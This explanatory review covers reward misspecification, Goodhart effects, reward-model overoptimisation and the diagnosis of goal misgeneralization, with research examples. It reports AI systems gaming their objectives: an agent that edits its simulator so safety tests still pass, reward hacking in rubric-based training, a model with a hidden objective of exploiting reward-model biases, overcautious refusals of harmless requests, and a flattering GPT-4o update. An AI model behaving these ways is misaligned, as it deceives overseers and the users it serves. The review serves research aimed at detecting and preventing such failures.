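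| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy is a good guide only for the first half of this path. At the start, revenue is scarce, so it takes few resources to increase. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the utility gained per unit of resource an attribute's sensitivity. It begins at 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for the other two attributes, so the designer chose the right pair to optimise. All four sensitivities are equal when every attribute reaches 5, and beyond that point revenue and engagement are the wrong pair.

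The main theorem is more general and describes a more severe loss. A robot that fully optimises any proxy with a missing attribute will eventually push true utility below any given level if two conditions hold. First, for every level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good form a bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Second, some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The platform's loss stops at 14.1 because, in that formula, a diversity score below zero would use up attention instead of freeing it.

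The theorem's first condition is that trade-offs worsen as they continue, either because each further gain is worth less or because it requires a larger sacrifice. This condition can fail. For example, suppose a robot's owner values a unit of cleanliness and a unit of quiet equally, however much she has of each, and the robot can always trade one for the other at that rate. The robot can then sacrifice quiet for cleanliness indefinitely without making her worse off. But trade-offs do worsen for most things people want, so the condition is reasonable.

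Where the conditions hold, an engineer can predict that a failure will occur and part of its form, because the omitted attributes are the ones that fall. She can't use the theorem to predict when, because the platform's decline begins when the sensitivities become equal, and calculating them requires the true utility function, which she couldn't write down.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify two ways to prevent the loss. If the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant, any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain, though this is hard to do when nobody has listed those attributes. The person can also replace the proxy as the world changes. This doesn't help in the worst case, where the robot might destroy a great deal of diversity for a trivial gain in revenue, so the only safe instruction is to switch it off at once. But if the robot wastes no resources, a proxy made of the most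 sensitive attributes guarantees improvement for a while, and the person must update it before the robot has changed the world too much. The two remedies can be combined by letting the robot trade only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one and updating the pair at each step, which leads to the best possible state.

### Agents that stop short of the maximum

The guarantee assumes that the robot optimises its proxy as far as possible. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that no realistic training process does this. A finite network can't represent the ideal policy exactly (approximation error), its training data are a limited sample of the situations it will meet (estimation error), and training stops before it finds the best policy for those data (optimisation error). The paper treats this as a further danger, since the trained system also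 departs from the objective its developers chose.

It also weakens the theorem as a forecast, though by how much depends on the case. The proof requires only that the proxy exceed the highest value it can take while true utility stays acceptable. On the platform, a proxy above 14 guarantees that users are worse off than at the start. The maximum is 14.14, so the robot has to get within 1% of it before the guarantee applies. A robot that stopped at 13 might have improved the platform or damaged it, depending on its path, and one that stopped at 10 might have reached the best possible state.

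So the theorem doesn't show that an ordinary training run will end badly. But imperfect training doesn't guarantee safety, because in the table true utility starts to fall when the proxy reaches 10, long before the proxy reaches its maximum.

### Nothing missing, but the wrong weights

The theorem covers only proxies that leave out an attribute that matters to the person. Neth (2026) objected that a proxy can be simpler than a person's values and still respond to every attribute she cares about. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes this objection and responds by studying proxies that rise with every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates.

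Their result concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where improving one attribute means worsening another. If the attributes have finite limits, some proxy that increases with every attribute leads to an outcome as bad as a given level if and only if the frontier contains a point that bad. In their restaurant example, the attributes are the number of meals an agent serves and customer satisfaction. At one point on the frontier, the agent serves as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody, and some proxy that increases with both attributes has its maximum there.

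A proxy that includes every attribute can lead to a worse outcome than one that omits some, depending on its weights. In the platform example, suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the designer includes all four but gives revenue a weight of 100 and the others a weight of 1. Optimising this proxy brings revenue to almost 10 and each of the others to 0.1, for a true utility of 10.3. The earlier proxy, which ignored diversity and well-being, led to a true utility of 14.1.

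Neth's objection broadens the theory but weakens its predictions. Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conditions, every proxy that omits an attribute leads to a loss. A proxy with wrong weights can lead to a bad outcome but need not, because slightly wrong weights may reduce true utility very little. On the platform, for example, weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1 would give a true utility of 18.9, against the best possible 20. A proxy that includes every attribute also rules out pure waste, because optimising it at least leads to the frontier.

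### A catastrophic proxy exists, but will training find it?

Cross and colleagues proved two further results about proxies that agree with people almost everywhere. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it hard enough always reduces true value to its minimum. Their smallest example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches.

| Setting | Value to people | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
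| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is wrong about one setting in four, and it chooses that one. In general, if people regard no state as perfect, one wrong score is enough for a catastrophe, however many states there are. If they regard some states as perfect, the proxy must misjudge all of those and one more, because a bad state could otherwise only tie with them. In a continuous world, a catastrophic proxy can satisfy any limit on how often, and by how much, it disagrees with people, because it can match the true values everywhere except for a thin spike at the worst state.

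These theorems show only that a failure is possible, and such results are easy to obtain. Skalse and colleagues had already shown that if an agent can choose among all policies, including random mixtures, reward hacking is possible unless the two reward functions rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant.

Cross and colleagues say they have not shown that catastrophic proxies are likely, and they call the one in their continuous proof unnatural. Estimating the probability would require knowing how training distributes its errors. A railway yard with 20 switches, for example, has about a million settings.

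- Suppose training leaves one setting with a wrong score, at random, and only one setting causes a crash. The chance that the error falls on the crash is one in a million.
- Suppose instead that half the settings cause a crash, and each of these has an independent 1 in 50,000 chance of scoring above the best safe setting. About ten of them will, and the chance that at least one does is over 99.99%.

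In both yards the agent's scores are right for at least 99.99% of settings, so a test on random settings would hardly distinguish the two yards. The second yard is dangerous because the agent searches every setting and picks the highest score, and with half a million chances for a bad error, at least one is almost certain. To judge whether a possible failure is likely, an engineer needs to know how many bad options the agent can reach, as well as how often its scores are wrong.

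Some evidence suggests that training favours simple functions. Cross and colleagues note that whether this makes a spike at the worst state improbable depends on the language used to measure simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann met the same difficulty with human planners. Until someone describes the errors of real reward models in these terms, we know that such a spike can exist, but how likely it is remains a matter of judgement.

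### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, tried to show that failure is the normal result when a very capable agent pursues an objective that scores outcomes and ignores how the agent brought them about. A reward for curing cancer by any method is one such objective.

Marklund and colleagues start by comparing two robots that are ignorant in different ways. The first acts at random, so it will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is superintelligent and pursues a randomly chosen goal. Because it is competent, it would rearrange the world to suit that goal, and the result would probably be terrible. The paper defines a catastrophe as an outcome worse than some threshold between these two outcomes.

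They then asked how much an objective must reveal about people's preferences for a fully capable agent to stay above the threshold. The answer is

bits of information ≥ (1 / a) × D

Here a is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips. The first coin lands heads with probability equal to the safety threshold, and the second with probability close to the value that an agent with an arbitrary goal would achieve, plus half the standard deviation of that value. D roughly reflects the information needed to identify one safe outcome. That outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the designer needs a list of about 1 / a alternatives.

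Suppose the coins land heads with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001, and no outcome is attainable more than one time in a billion. Then D is about 4 bits, and the objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. The comparisons that Ouyang and colleagues collected could supply at most about 1.2 million bits, if every ranking had covered nine responses and every comparison had carried a full bit. For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

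The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Human preferences don't fit this assumption, since someone who likes a clean kitchen on Monday will also like one on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups, with values that are equal within each group and independent between groups. They argue that the bound would stay large, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable.

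That step is the weakest in the argument. A capable agent may be unable to bring about one exact sequence of events at a power company but still find it easy to keep the grid running much as it did yesterday. If a broad group of safe outcomes is nearly always attainable, a is close to 1 and the bound is small. The same paper notes that an agent that does nothing preserves the grid's present state, so at least one such group seems to exist.

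A reward model built from a pretrained language model doesn't have to get all its information about human values from labelers, because the language model was already trained on a great deal of text about them. It has also learned facts about the environment, whereas the theorem assumes that the proxy contains no information about the environment beyond what people's preferences imply. The theorem is a sound account of how an outcome-based objective could fail, but it doesn't show that objectives trained on human text do fail that way.

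Even under its own assumptions, the theorem does not establish when a failure will occur or what form it will take. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, an agent must reduce power cuts and pass periodic simulation tests. Protective shutdowns cause most of the cuts, so the agent relaxes the safety limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who thought of this could forbid it, but they argue that there are too many such failures for anyone to exclude them all in advance.

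They also proved a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. However little information a designer can convey, some proxy, optimised to some limited degree, does better than acting in ignorance, as long as the options available in ignorance are not all equally good. In the three-output example, the flawed proxy raised average quality from 0.743 to 0.862 before doing any harm. A poor proxy can therefore still be useful, but this is another existence proof, and it doesn't give engineers a way to find the right degree of optimisation.

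### Measuring when the decline begins

Researchers have had to run experiments to learn when failures will occur. In the classic study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, whose judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of training. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's choices, optimised against the proxies and measured how the gold score changed. It rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then levelled off and fell.

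One of their methods was best-of-n selection, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For this they fitted the formula

gain in gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants for a given proxy. The gain peaks at d = α / 2β and has vanished by d = α / β, so the whole benefit is gone by four times the divergence at the peak. The constants varied smoothly with the size of the reward model. An engineer could therefore estimate the turning point for a new proxy from measurements on others, provided that she had a gold score to measure them with. The curves depended less cleanly on the amount of training data.

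In a second study from 2022, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents of varying capability on flawed rewards in four simulated environments. More capable agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. In some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold, which is a reason to distrust predictions based on smooth curves.

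The three-output example suggests how this can happen if an agent always gives the output with the highest proxy score among those it has discovered. While it knows only the two common outputs, it gives output 1, which has a quality of 0.9. When it becomes capable enough to discover output 3, it switches to that output, and quality drops to 0.4 in a single step. Its earlier record would have contained no sign of the drop, and the proxy score would have risen only from 0.62 to 0.64.

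Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, returned to the question that the 2022 curves had left open, which is how the amount of comparison data affects the result. In their model, the quality of possible responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain satisfies

gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

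where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If K is small, more data can't raise the ceiling. If data are scarce, further optimisation can't. So the KL allowance should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is very slowly. If the best gain is proportional to √(log M), doubling what 600 comparisons achieve would take about 130 billion.

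The test used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Best-of-n selection then chose from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain achieved. Curves based on √M and M explained only 80.3% and 57.1%, so the finding that returns diminish steeply is secure.

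The exact formula is less certain. A curve based on log M, without the square root, fitted about as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation. The square-root version fitted the two larger proxies better when the labels were free of noise, but log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better under realistic noise, which changed a third of the labels.

This law predicts how much an engineer can gain but not when she will start to lose. In the theory, the proxy is the best possible estimate of quality given the data. Such a proxy never leads to an expected loss, so gains reach a ceiling and stay there. The falling curves of 2022 must come from another defect in real reward models, such as overconfidence about unusual responses, which the theory doesn't cover. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold model to find each peak, and they selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training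 a policy.

An engineer with no independent measure of quality cannot locate the breaking point in advance. Maier and colleagues claim that nobody can, which goes too far, because both sets of experiments show regularities that carry over from one proxy to another. They also argue that the worst kind of breakdown, in which true utility falls without limit, is plausibly the default, since nobody can show that a given proxy avoids it. But being unable to tell which kind of proxy one has is only a reason for caution, not evidence that the proxy is of the worst kind.

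### Why the curve can take other shapes

The rise and fall in these experiments is only one possible pattern, though it is so familiar that people sometimes treat it as the only one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues on selecting among sampled responses. They found four possible patterns as optimisation increases: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. Wahi adds a simple case of steady improvement. If a proxy equals true quality plus a constant, every score is wrong, but optimising the proxy can only help.

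Small changes to the three-output example produce all four. The next table gives the average quality of the response that best-of-n selection would keep. The starting probabilities are still 49%, 49% and 2%, and in the first three columns of results the qualities are still 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. In the last column, the rare output has a quality of 1.0, and the proxy correctly ranks it first but wrongly ranks the 0.6 output above the 0.9 one.

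| Responses sampled | Proxy is quality plus a constant | Original proxy | Proxy ranks all three backwards | Proxy is right only about the rare output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.95 |

The original proxy ranks 92% of pairs correctly and ends at 0.47, while the proxy in the last column ranks only 8% correctly but ends at 0.95. Accuracy on typical outputs predicts the first few steps of optimisation fairly well, because those steps select from typical outputs. The end of the curve depends on the few highest-scoring outputs, which an ordinary accuracy test barely samples.

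An engineer who sampled five responses would also misjudge both proxies, keeping the original and discarding the other. So even an independent measure of quality can mislead her if she uses it only under gentle optimisation and assumes the trend will continue.

A proxy score can also rise without any improvement in quality. Wahi reports that a change to one system's prompt raised its pass rate with an automatic judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge rewarded, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

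### Seeing the failure before training

The form of a failure is often easier to predict than its timing. If the engineer knows that her proxy leaves something out, she can ask what competes with the attributes it includes. The platform's designer can foresee without a formula that ranking by revenue and engagement will crowd out diversity. The same reasoning applies to attributes that the proxy includes but weights too lightly.

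When she can't name what is missing, she can sample many responses from the starting model and read the ones with the highest proxy scores to preview what training will favour. In the three-output example, 100 samples would have an 87% chance of including output 3, which would rank first if it appeared. She would need someone who can recognise a bad answer when they read it, which is much easier than writing a formula for quality.

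The preview covers only what the starting model already produces fairly often. Wahi distinguishes the behaviour a method could in principle produce from the behaviour a particular search will find, and the two can differ greatly. If a flawed output has a starting probability of one in a million, a sample of 8,192 responses has less than a 1% chance of including it, and a 50% chance would require nearly 700,000 responses. Reinforcement learning can still make that output common if training samples it once and rewards it, or reaches it through a series of less extreme versions. Those versions are more frequent, so someone reading the top-scoring responses has a better chance of catching them.

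## When an agent fails, how can the cause be found?

Reading high-scoring responses before training will catch some failures, but others appear only once the agent is in use. The engineer then sees one piece of bad behaviour that several causes could explain. Suppose the household robot cleans the attic and leaves the kitchen dirty, although its owner cares far more about the kitchen. At least six things could have gone wrong.

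| Explanation | What happened | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted attribute | The reward has no term for the kitchen | Changing only the state of the kitchen leaves the score unchanged |
| Wrong human model | The owner preferred clips of attic cleaning because she thought the kitchen was already clean | She chooses differently once she knows the facts |
| Merged disagreement | The system pooled her answers with those of a husband who never cooks | Separate reward models for the two of them rank the rooms differently |
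| Spurious cue | The attic clips happened to be brighter, and the reward model learned to reward brightness | Changing only the lighting changes the score but not people's choices |
| Goal misgeneralization | The robot learned to go to the second door on the left | The reward favours the kitchen, but the robot competently cleans whatever room is behind that door |
| Incompetence | The robot can't open the kitchen door | The reward favours the kitchen, and the robot gets stuck at the door |

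The easiest test is to use the training reward to score what the robot did and what it should have done. If the failure scores at least as high, the reward is at fault, which points to the first four explanations. If the better behaviour scores higher, the robot didn't do what the reward favours, which points to goal misgeneralization or incompetence.

However, a reward can influence an agent only through behaviour that it scored during training. Suppose the reward model undervalues kitchens with red floors, and no house in training had one. Running the scoring test in the owner's red-floored kitchen would reveal this fault, but the fault can't have caused the robot's behaviour. The engineer should therefore repeat the test on situations from the training records.

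Among faults in the reward, a wrong model of the human is the hardest to confirm, because an engineer can't tell a person's mistakes from her wishes by her choices alone. New annotators won't help if they share the owner's false belief. The engineer has to change what the annotators know, for example by showing them the kitchen as well as the attic. Splitting the data by annotator is easier, but it requires a record of who gave each answer. Without that record, distributional preference learning can reveal that a conflict exists, but not what caused it.

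### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

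Four of the six explanations can be ruled out easily. The reward is a fixed rule that gives 1 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise, so there was no human feedback to misread or merge and no reward model to learn a spurious cue. The rule also doesn't omit what matters, since it scores getting the coin above running past it. That leaves goal misgeneralization and incompetence, which the researchers distinguished by where the agent ended up. An incompetent agent dies or gets stuck, and reaches neither the coin nor the end. An agent that reaches the end without the coin has the necessary skills but is using them to pursue a different goal.

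*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) supports this diagnosis with a fix. It replicated the result and then varied the coin's position during training. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could collect coins anywhere. The reward rule had not changed, so the lack of variety in the training levels must have contributed to the failure.

Counting coins would have been a poor way to find the problem. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50%. Without that baseline, the standard agent's result would look like partial success. The paper suggests that the difference may reflect only the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The 2021 study used a similar baseline, calculating how often an agent that ignored the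 coin would touch it by accident. Even agents that had always trained with the coin at the end misgeneralized less often than this baseline, so they weren't completely indifferent to it.

### Rewards that pass their tests

When a reward is learned, the scoring test can expose a fault that ordinary accuracy checks miss. Tien, He and colleagues showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), using three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch. They generated the preferences from a known true reward so they could check every result against it. For each task, they trained a reward network on 52,326 comparisons, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

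| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Learned reward's score for its own policy | Learned reward's score for the true-reward policy | Success of its own policy | Success of the true-reward policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 | 3.4 | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 | 124.0 | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 | 10.3 | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the learned reward scored the worse policy higher. The robots were doing what the learned reward favoured, so better reinforcement learning would not have fixed the problem.

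The feeding robot's learned reward relied on a spurious cue. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower signed distance to the mouth, which becomes negative once the spoon passes it, so a spoon behind the person's head scored better than one in the mouth. In the reaching task, fast joint movements were slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

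The researchers then tried removing possible causes. The reaching robot did much better without joint angles and speeds in the reward network's input. Removing irrelevant features didn't help the feeding robot, because its misleading feature, the spoon's position, also matters to the task.

Another experiment tested whether a feeding robot failed because its learned reward omitted an attribute or because the robot couldn't do the task. When the reward network received all the information relevant to feeding, the resulting policy succeeded 97% of the time. When the network received no information about the food, success fell to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food. The robot could therefore do the task without that information, and it failed because the reward had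 been learned without it.

An engineer should test a learned reward on behaviour the agent produces after training. Tien and colleagues found that, on the original training data, rewards learned from noisy preferences looked closer to the true reward than those learned from clean preferences, but they were further from it in the situations that the trained robots got into. These experiments used small networks and artificial preferences, but the gap between test accuracy and behaviour was too large to dismiss as chance.

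### A model that stopped answering

Later work with language models shows how a faulty reward can make a model look incompetent. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions. They deliberately used a reward that counted only citations, legal jargon and length. The model's accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

After training, the share of the model's responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, which accounts for the whole drop in accuracy. When the model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training. But the 65.7% figure rests on about 35 answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 79%. On a smaller test set, accuracy among answered questions fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, which is one right answer out of five. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether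 training damaged the model's legal reasoning.

The scoring test shows that the reward was at fault. A bare "Answer: Yes" would score about −1.1, while responses in the second half of training averaged about 1.0. But there are two ways the reward could have led to missing answers. The model may have learned not to commit to an answer, or its responses may have become so long that they were cut off before the answer, which the prompt required at the end. The limit was 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and responses in the second half of training averaged 250. Running the trained model with a higher limit would help distinguish these explanations, but Sahoo and Shenk left that test for future work. If the responses were cut off, asking for the answer first should fix the problem, but a model that has learned not to commit may also need a penalty for missing answers.

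They also tracked the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, which was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The correlation stayed near zero and ended at −0.02, which is good evidence that the gains on the proxy had nothing to do with correctness. It is less useful for working out when the failure began, because the proxy never measured correctness. Also, once most responses have no answer, the true reward is nearly always 0 and varies too little for a correlation to be informative.

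Another of their diagnostic scores, designed to detect text that merely looked lawyerly, failed because it depended mostly on length, which the proxy also rewarded. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, so the score could no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A useful diagnostic has to measure something the proxy doesn't reward. The study used one model and one training run, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other models or runs.

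### Finding when a failure began

An engineer who knows when a failure began can compare responses from just before and just after. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an automated auditor could find that point. In rubric-based training, an AI judge scores responses against written criteria. The researchers added a second judge that gave a 0.5 bonus to any response with a chosen feature (particular words, a fixed format, a friendly tone or self-praise). A 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. Because the researchers recorded the two judges' scores separately, they could estimate when the exploitation began.

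The auditor was an AI agent that could see the prompts, the responses, the rubrics and the combined score, but not the bonus. It could examine any training step and run its own calculations. The best version detected the hacking in all six runs and estimated when it began with an average error of 20 steps. General-purpose coding agents also detected it in every run, with average errors of 33 to 70 steps. Simpler monitors, which read a fixed sample of the model's reasoning and answers, missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and showing them the scores didn't help.

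In the successful cases the researchers examined, the auditor compared early and late responses, looked for a feature that had become more common, and measured how often it appeared at various steps. It then took a closer look at the period of fastest growth. In one run, it found that responses had begun to end with a phrase containing "feel free" and dated the change to step 91, which exactly matched the researchers' estimate.

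An earlier version, using a different language model, misdated the hacking in a run where the bonus rewarded the word "empower". It looked mainly at the first and last steps, and it recognised the hacking but dated it to step 631, when the problem was most obvious. The hacking had actually started around step 116. Wang and colleagues recommend that human auditors also look for the start of the rise, and check that the feature was rare beforehand and continued to earn high scores afterwards.

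An auditor can date the hacking accurately and still misdiagnose it. In a run where the bonus rewarded self-praise, one version of the auditor was off by only one step, but it described the problem as a formatting template. The six runs also can't be used to estimate how often the auditor raises false alarms, because all of them contained hacking. Each run had only one planted bias, whereas a real judge may have several that interact.

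In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic set human auditors a broader problem. They taught a language model about a list of supposed biases in reward models, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited biases on the list that it hadn't been trained to exploit, so it seemed to have acquired a general objective of scoring well with reward models. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong, and the objective was found by all three teams that could examine its weights and training data, but not by the one that could only query it. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access helps. The training data also included documents describing the biases, and an accidental failure might not leave such a clue.

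### Looking inside a reward

Sometimes an engineer has the trained model but not the reward behind it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to reconstruct that reward by comparing the model's responses with those of the model it started from. If training with a KL penalty finds the best policy, it multiplies each response's probability by an amount that depends on its reward. Rearranging the formula gives

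r(x, y) = β · log( π(y given x) / π₀(y given x) ) + a constant for each prompt

where π and π₀ are again the trained and starting models, and β is the strength of the penalty.

IR³ estimates this reward by training a network to pick out the trained model's response when it is mixed with four from the starting model. In tests on five known reward models, the rank correlation between the reconstructed and original scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as at least 0.89 in every case.

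The next step is to find out what raises the reconstructed reward. IR³ uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down another network's activity into a small number of active features, and calculates how much each feature adds to the reward. It then flags features that add unusually large amounts on known examples of reward hacking. For a model that wrote overlong answers, it flagged 22 features, which the researchers grouped into elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding. In pairs of one hacked and one normal response, the flagged features identified the hacked one 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the type of hacking, compared with 68% to 72% for the original reward score.

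The best evidence for the diagnosis comes from trying to correct the fault it identified. In a model that was too cautious, penalising the flagged features during further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. If the flagged features were unrelated to the excessive caution, penalising them would probably not have reduced refusals of harmless requests alone.

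But IR³ needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so someone must already have recognised the failure. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that different rewards can produce the same policy. The trained model acts as if it were maximising the reconstructed reward, but that reward could differ from the one it received in training. On CoinRun's training levels, for instance, a reward for reaching the wall would explain the agent's behaviour as well as a reward for the coin. To tell a faulty reward from goal misgeneralization, the engineer would still need to compare the reconstructed reward with the original reward.

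Even with the original reward model, it can be hard to tell which of its components matter. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared two ways of finding them. Attribution calculates how much each component adds to the final score. Patching replaces a component's activity on a good answer with its activity on a bad one and measures how the score changes. Across 64 components in each of two reward models, the average rank correlations between the two methods' results were −0.256 and −0.027, so a large contribution to the score did not indicate that patching the component would have a large effect. In one comparison, a component in the last layer contributed the most, at 5.6 points, but patching it had almost no effect, while patching a component in the first layer changed the score by 30 points.

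The evidence is thinner than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract mentions about 695 pairs of answers per model, but the comparison of attribution with patching used only three: one for helpfulness, one for correctness and one for safety. The tests for particular biases, such as a preference for confident answers, used only one to three pairs each, so their results are too unreliable to support a diagnosis. Nadaf suggests that attribution and patching disagree because other parts of the network compensate for a missing component. This is a poor explanation for the component in the last layer, since no later layer can compensate for it. That component may add about the same amount to good and bad answers, in which case swapping its activity would make little difference. Whatever the reason, an engineer who suspects that a component caused a failure should change it and see what happens.

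### Do the categories presuppose a true objective?

Calling the CoinRun failure goal misgeneralization implies that the reward was correct, but a reward can be correct only relative to an objective the designers had in mind. Alex Turner criticised this way of thinking in two essays from 2022. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, he argued that reward strengthens whatever patterns of thought led to it, and that a trained agent need not want reward. In *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems*, he criticised the plan of writing a reward that captures everything people want and then making an agent adopt it, comparing a reward to a chisel, which can carve a good statue without looking like one.

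CoinRun supports his argument. On the training levels, the coin was always next to the wall, so a reward for collecting it and a reward for reaching the end would have been practically the same. The claim that the reward was correct depends on which behavior would have been rewarded on levels outside the training set.

*My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation*, a forum post that covers the same example, objects that a failure can have several causes. It suggests that the fault in CoinRun might lie in the reward, the training levels, the learning algorithm or some combination. It proposes, among other things, a larger reward for reaching the coin quickly. But if the coin is always at the end, that reward would encourage running to the wall just as much. Moving the coin is known to work. Experiments can therefore show which proposed repairs address a failure,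 even though it may have several causes.

The distinction between a wrong reward and wrong generalisation is also less clear when the reward is learned. The feeding robot's reward was wrong because the reward network had generalised badly from correct preferences, so the failure counts as wrong generalisation in the reward network but as a wrong reward for the policy. The distinction is still useful to an engineer, who would fix the reward network with more varied comparisons but the CoinRun agent with more varied levels.

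A commenter on the forum post defended such categories because people use them to plan as well as to describe failures. A hard problem may become manageable if solving each part separately would solve the whole, and a list of root causes doesn't offer such a plan. The commenter argued that a division should be judged partly by whether it helps people find solutions, but did not claim that the division into inner and outer alignment was a good one.

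Turner's objection is strongest when people disagree. If the owner wants a clean kitchen and her husband wants a clean attic, the same reward can be wrong for her and right for him. But the scoring test requires only a judgement that one behaviour was worse than another, and a statement of whose judgement it is, rather than a complete true objective. That is usually enough to decide whether to work on the reward or on the agent's training.

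Diagnosis won't always identify a single cause. *CoinRun* describes an agent with a different learning algorithm, which kept learning on the test levels without receiving reward there. That agent went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck. Changing the algorithm and varying the training levels can both help, so there may be no answer to which was the real problem. An engineer can choose the repair that is cheaper or more reliable.

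## What do failures of deployed and production-trained systems show?

In most of the diagnosis experiments, researchers had planted the fault or already knew the true reward. A company investigating its own system has neither advantage, and outsiders often have only the company's account of what happened. Three cases come closer to ordinary practice: a ChatGPT update that flattered its users, an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat on real training tasks, and a break-in by OpenAI agents at another company. For each, we need to know what objective the developer used, what it expected, which checks missed the problem and how anyone established the cause, because the answers help show whether a simplified model of preferences explains the failure.

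### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes the update as sycophantic, but the explanation for the cause of this behaviour comes only from OpenAI.

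OpenAI wanted to make GPT‑4o's default personality more intuitive and effective. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

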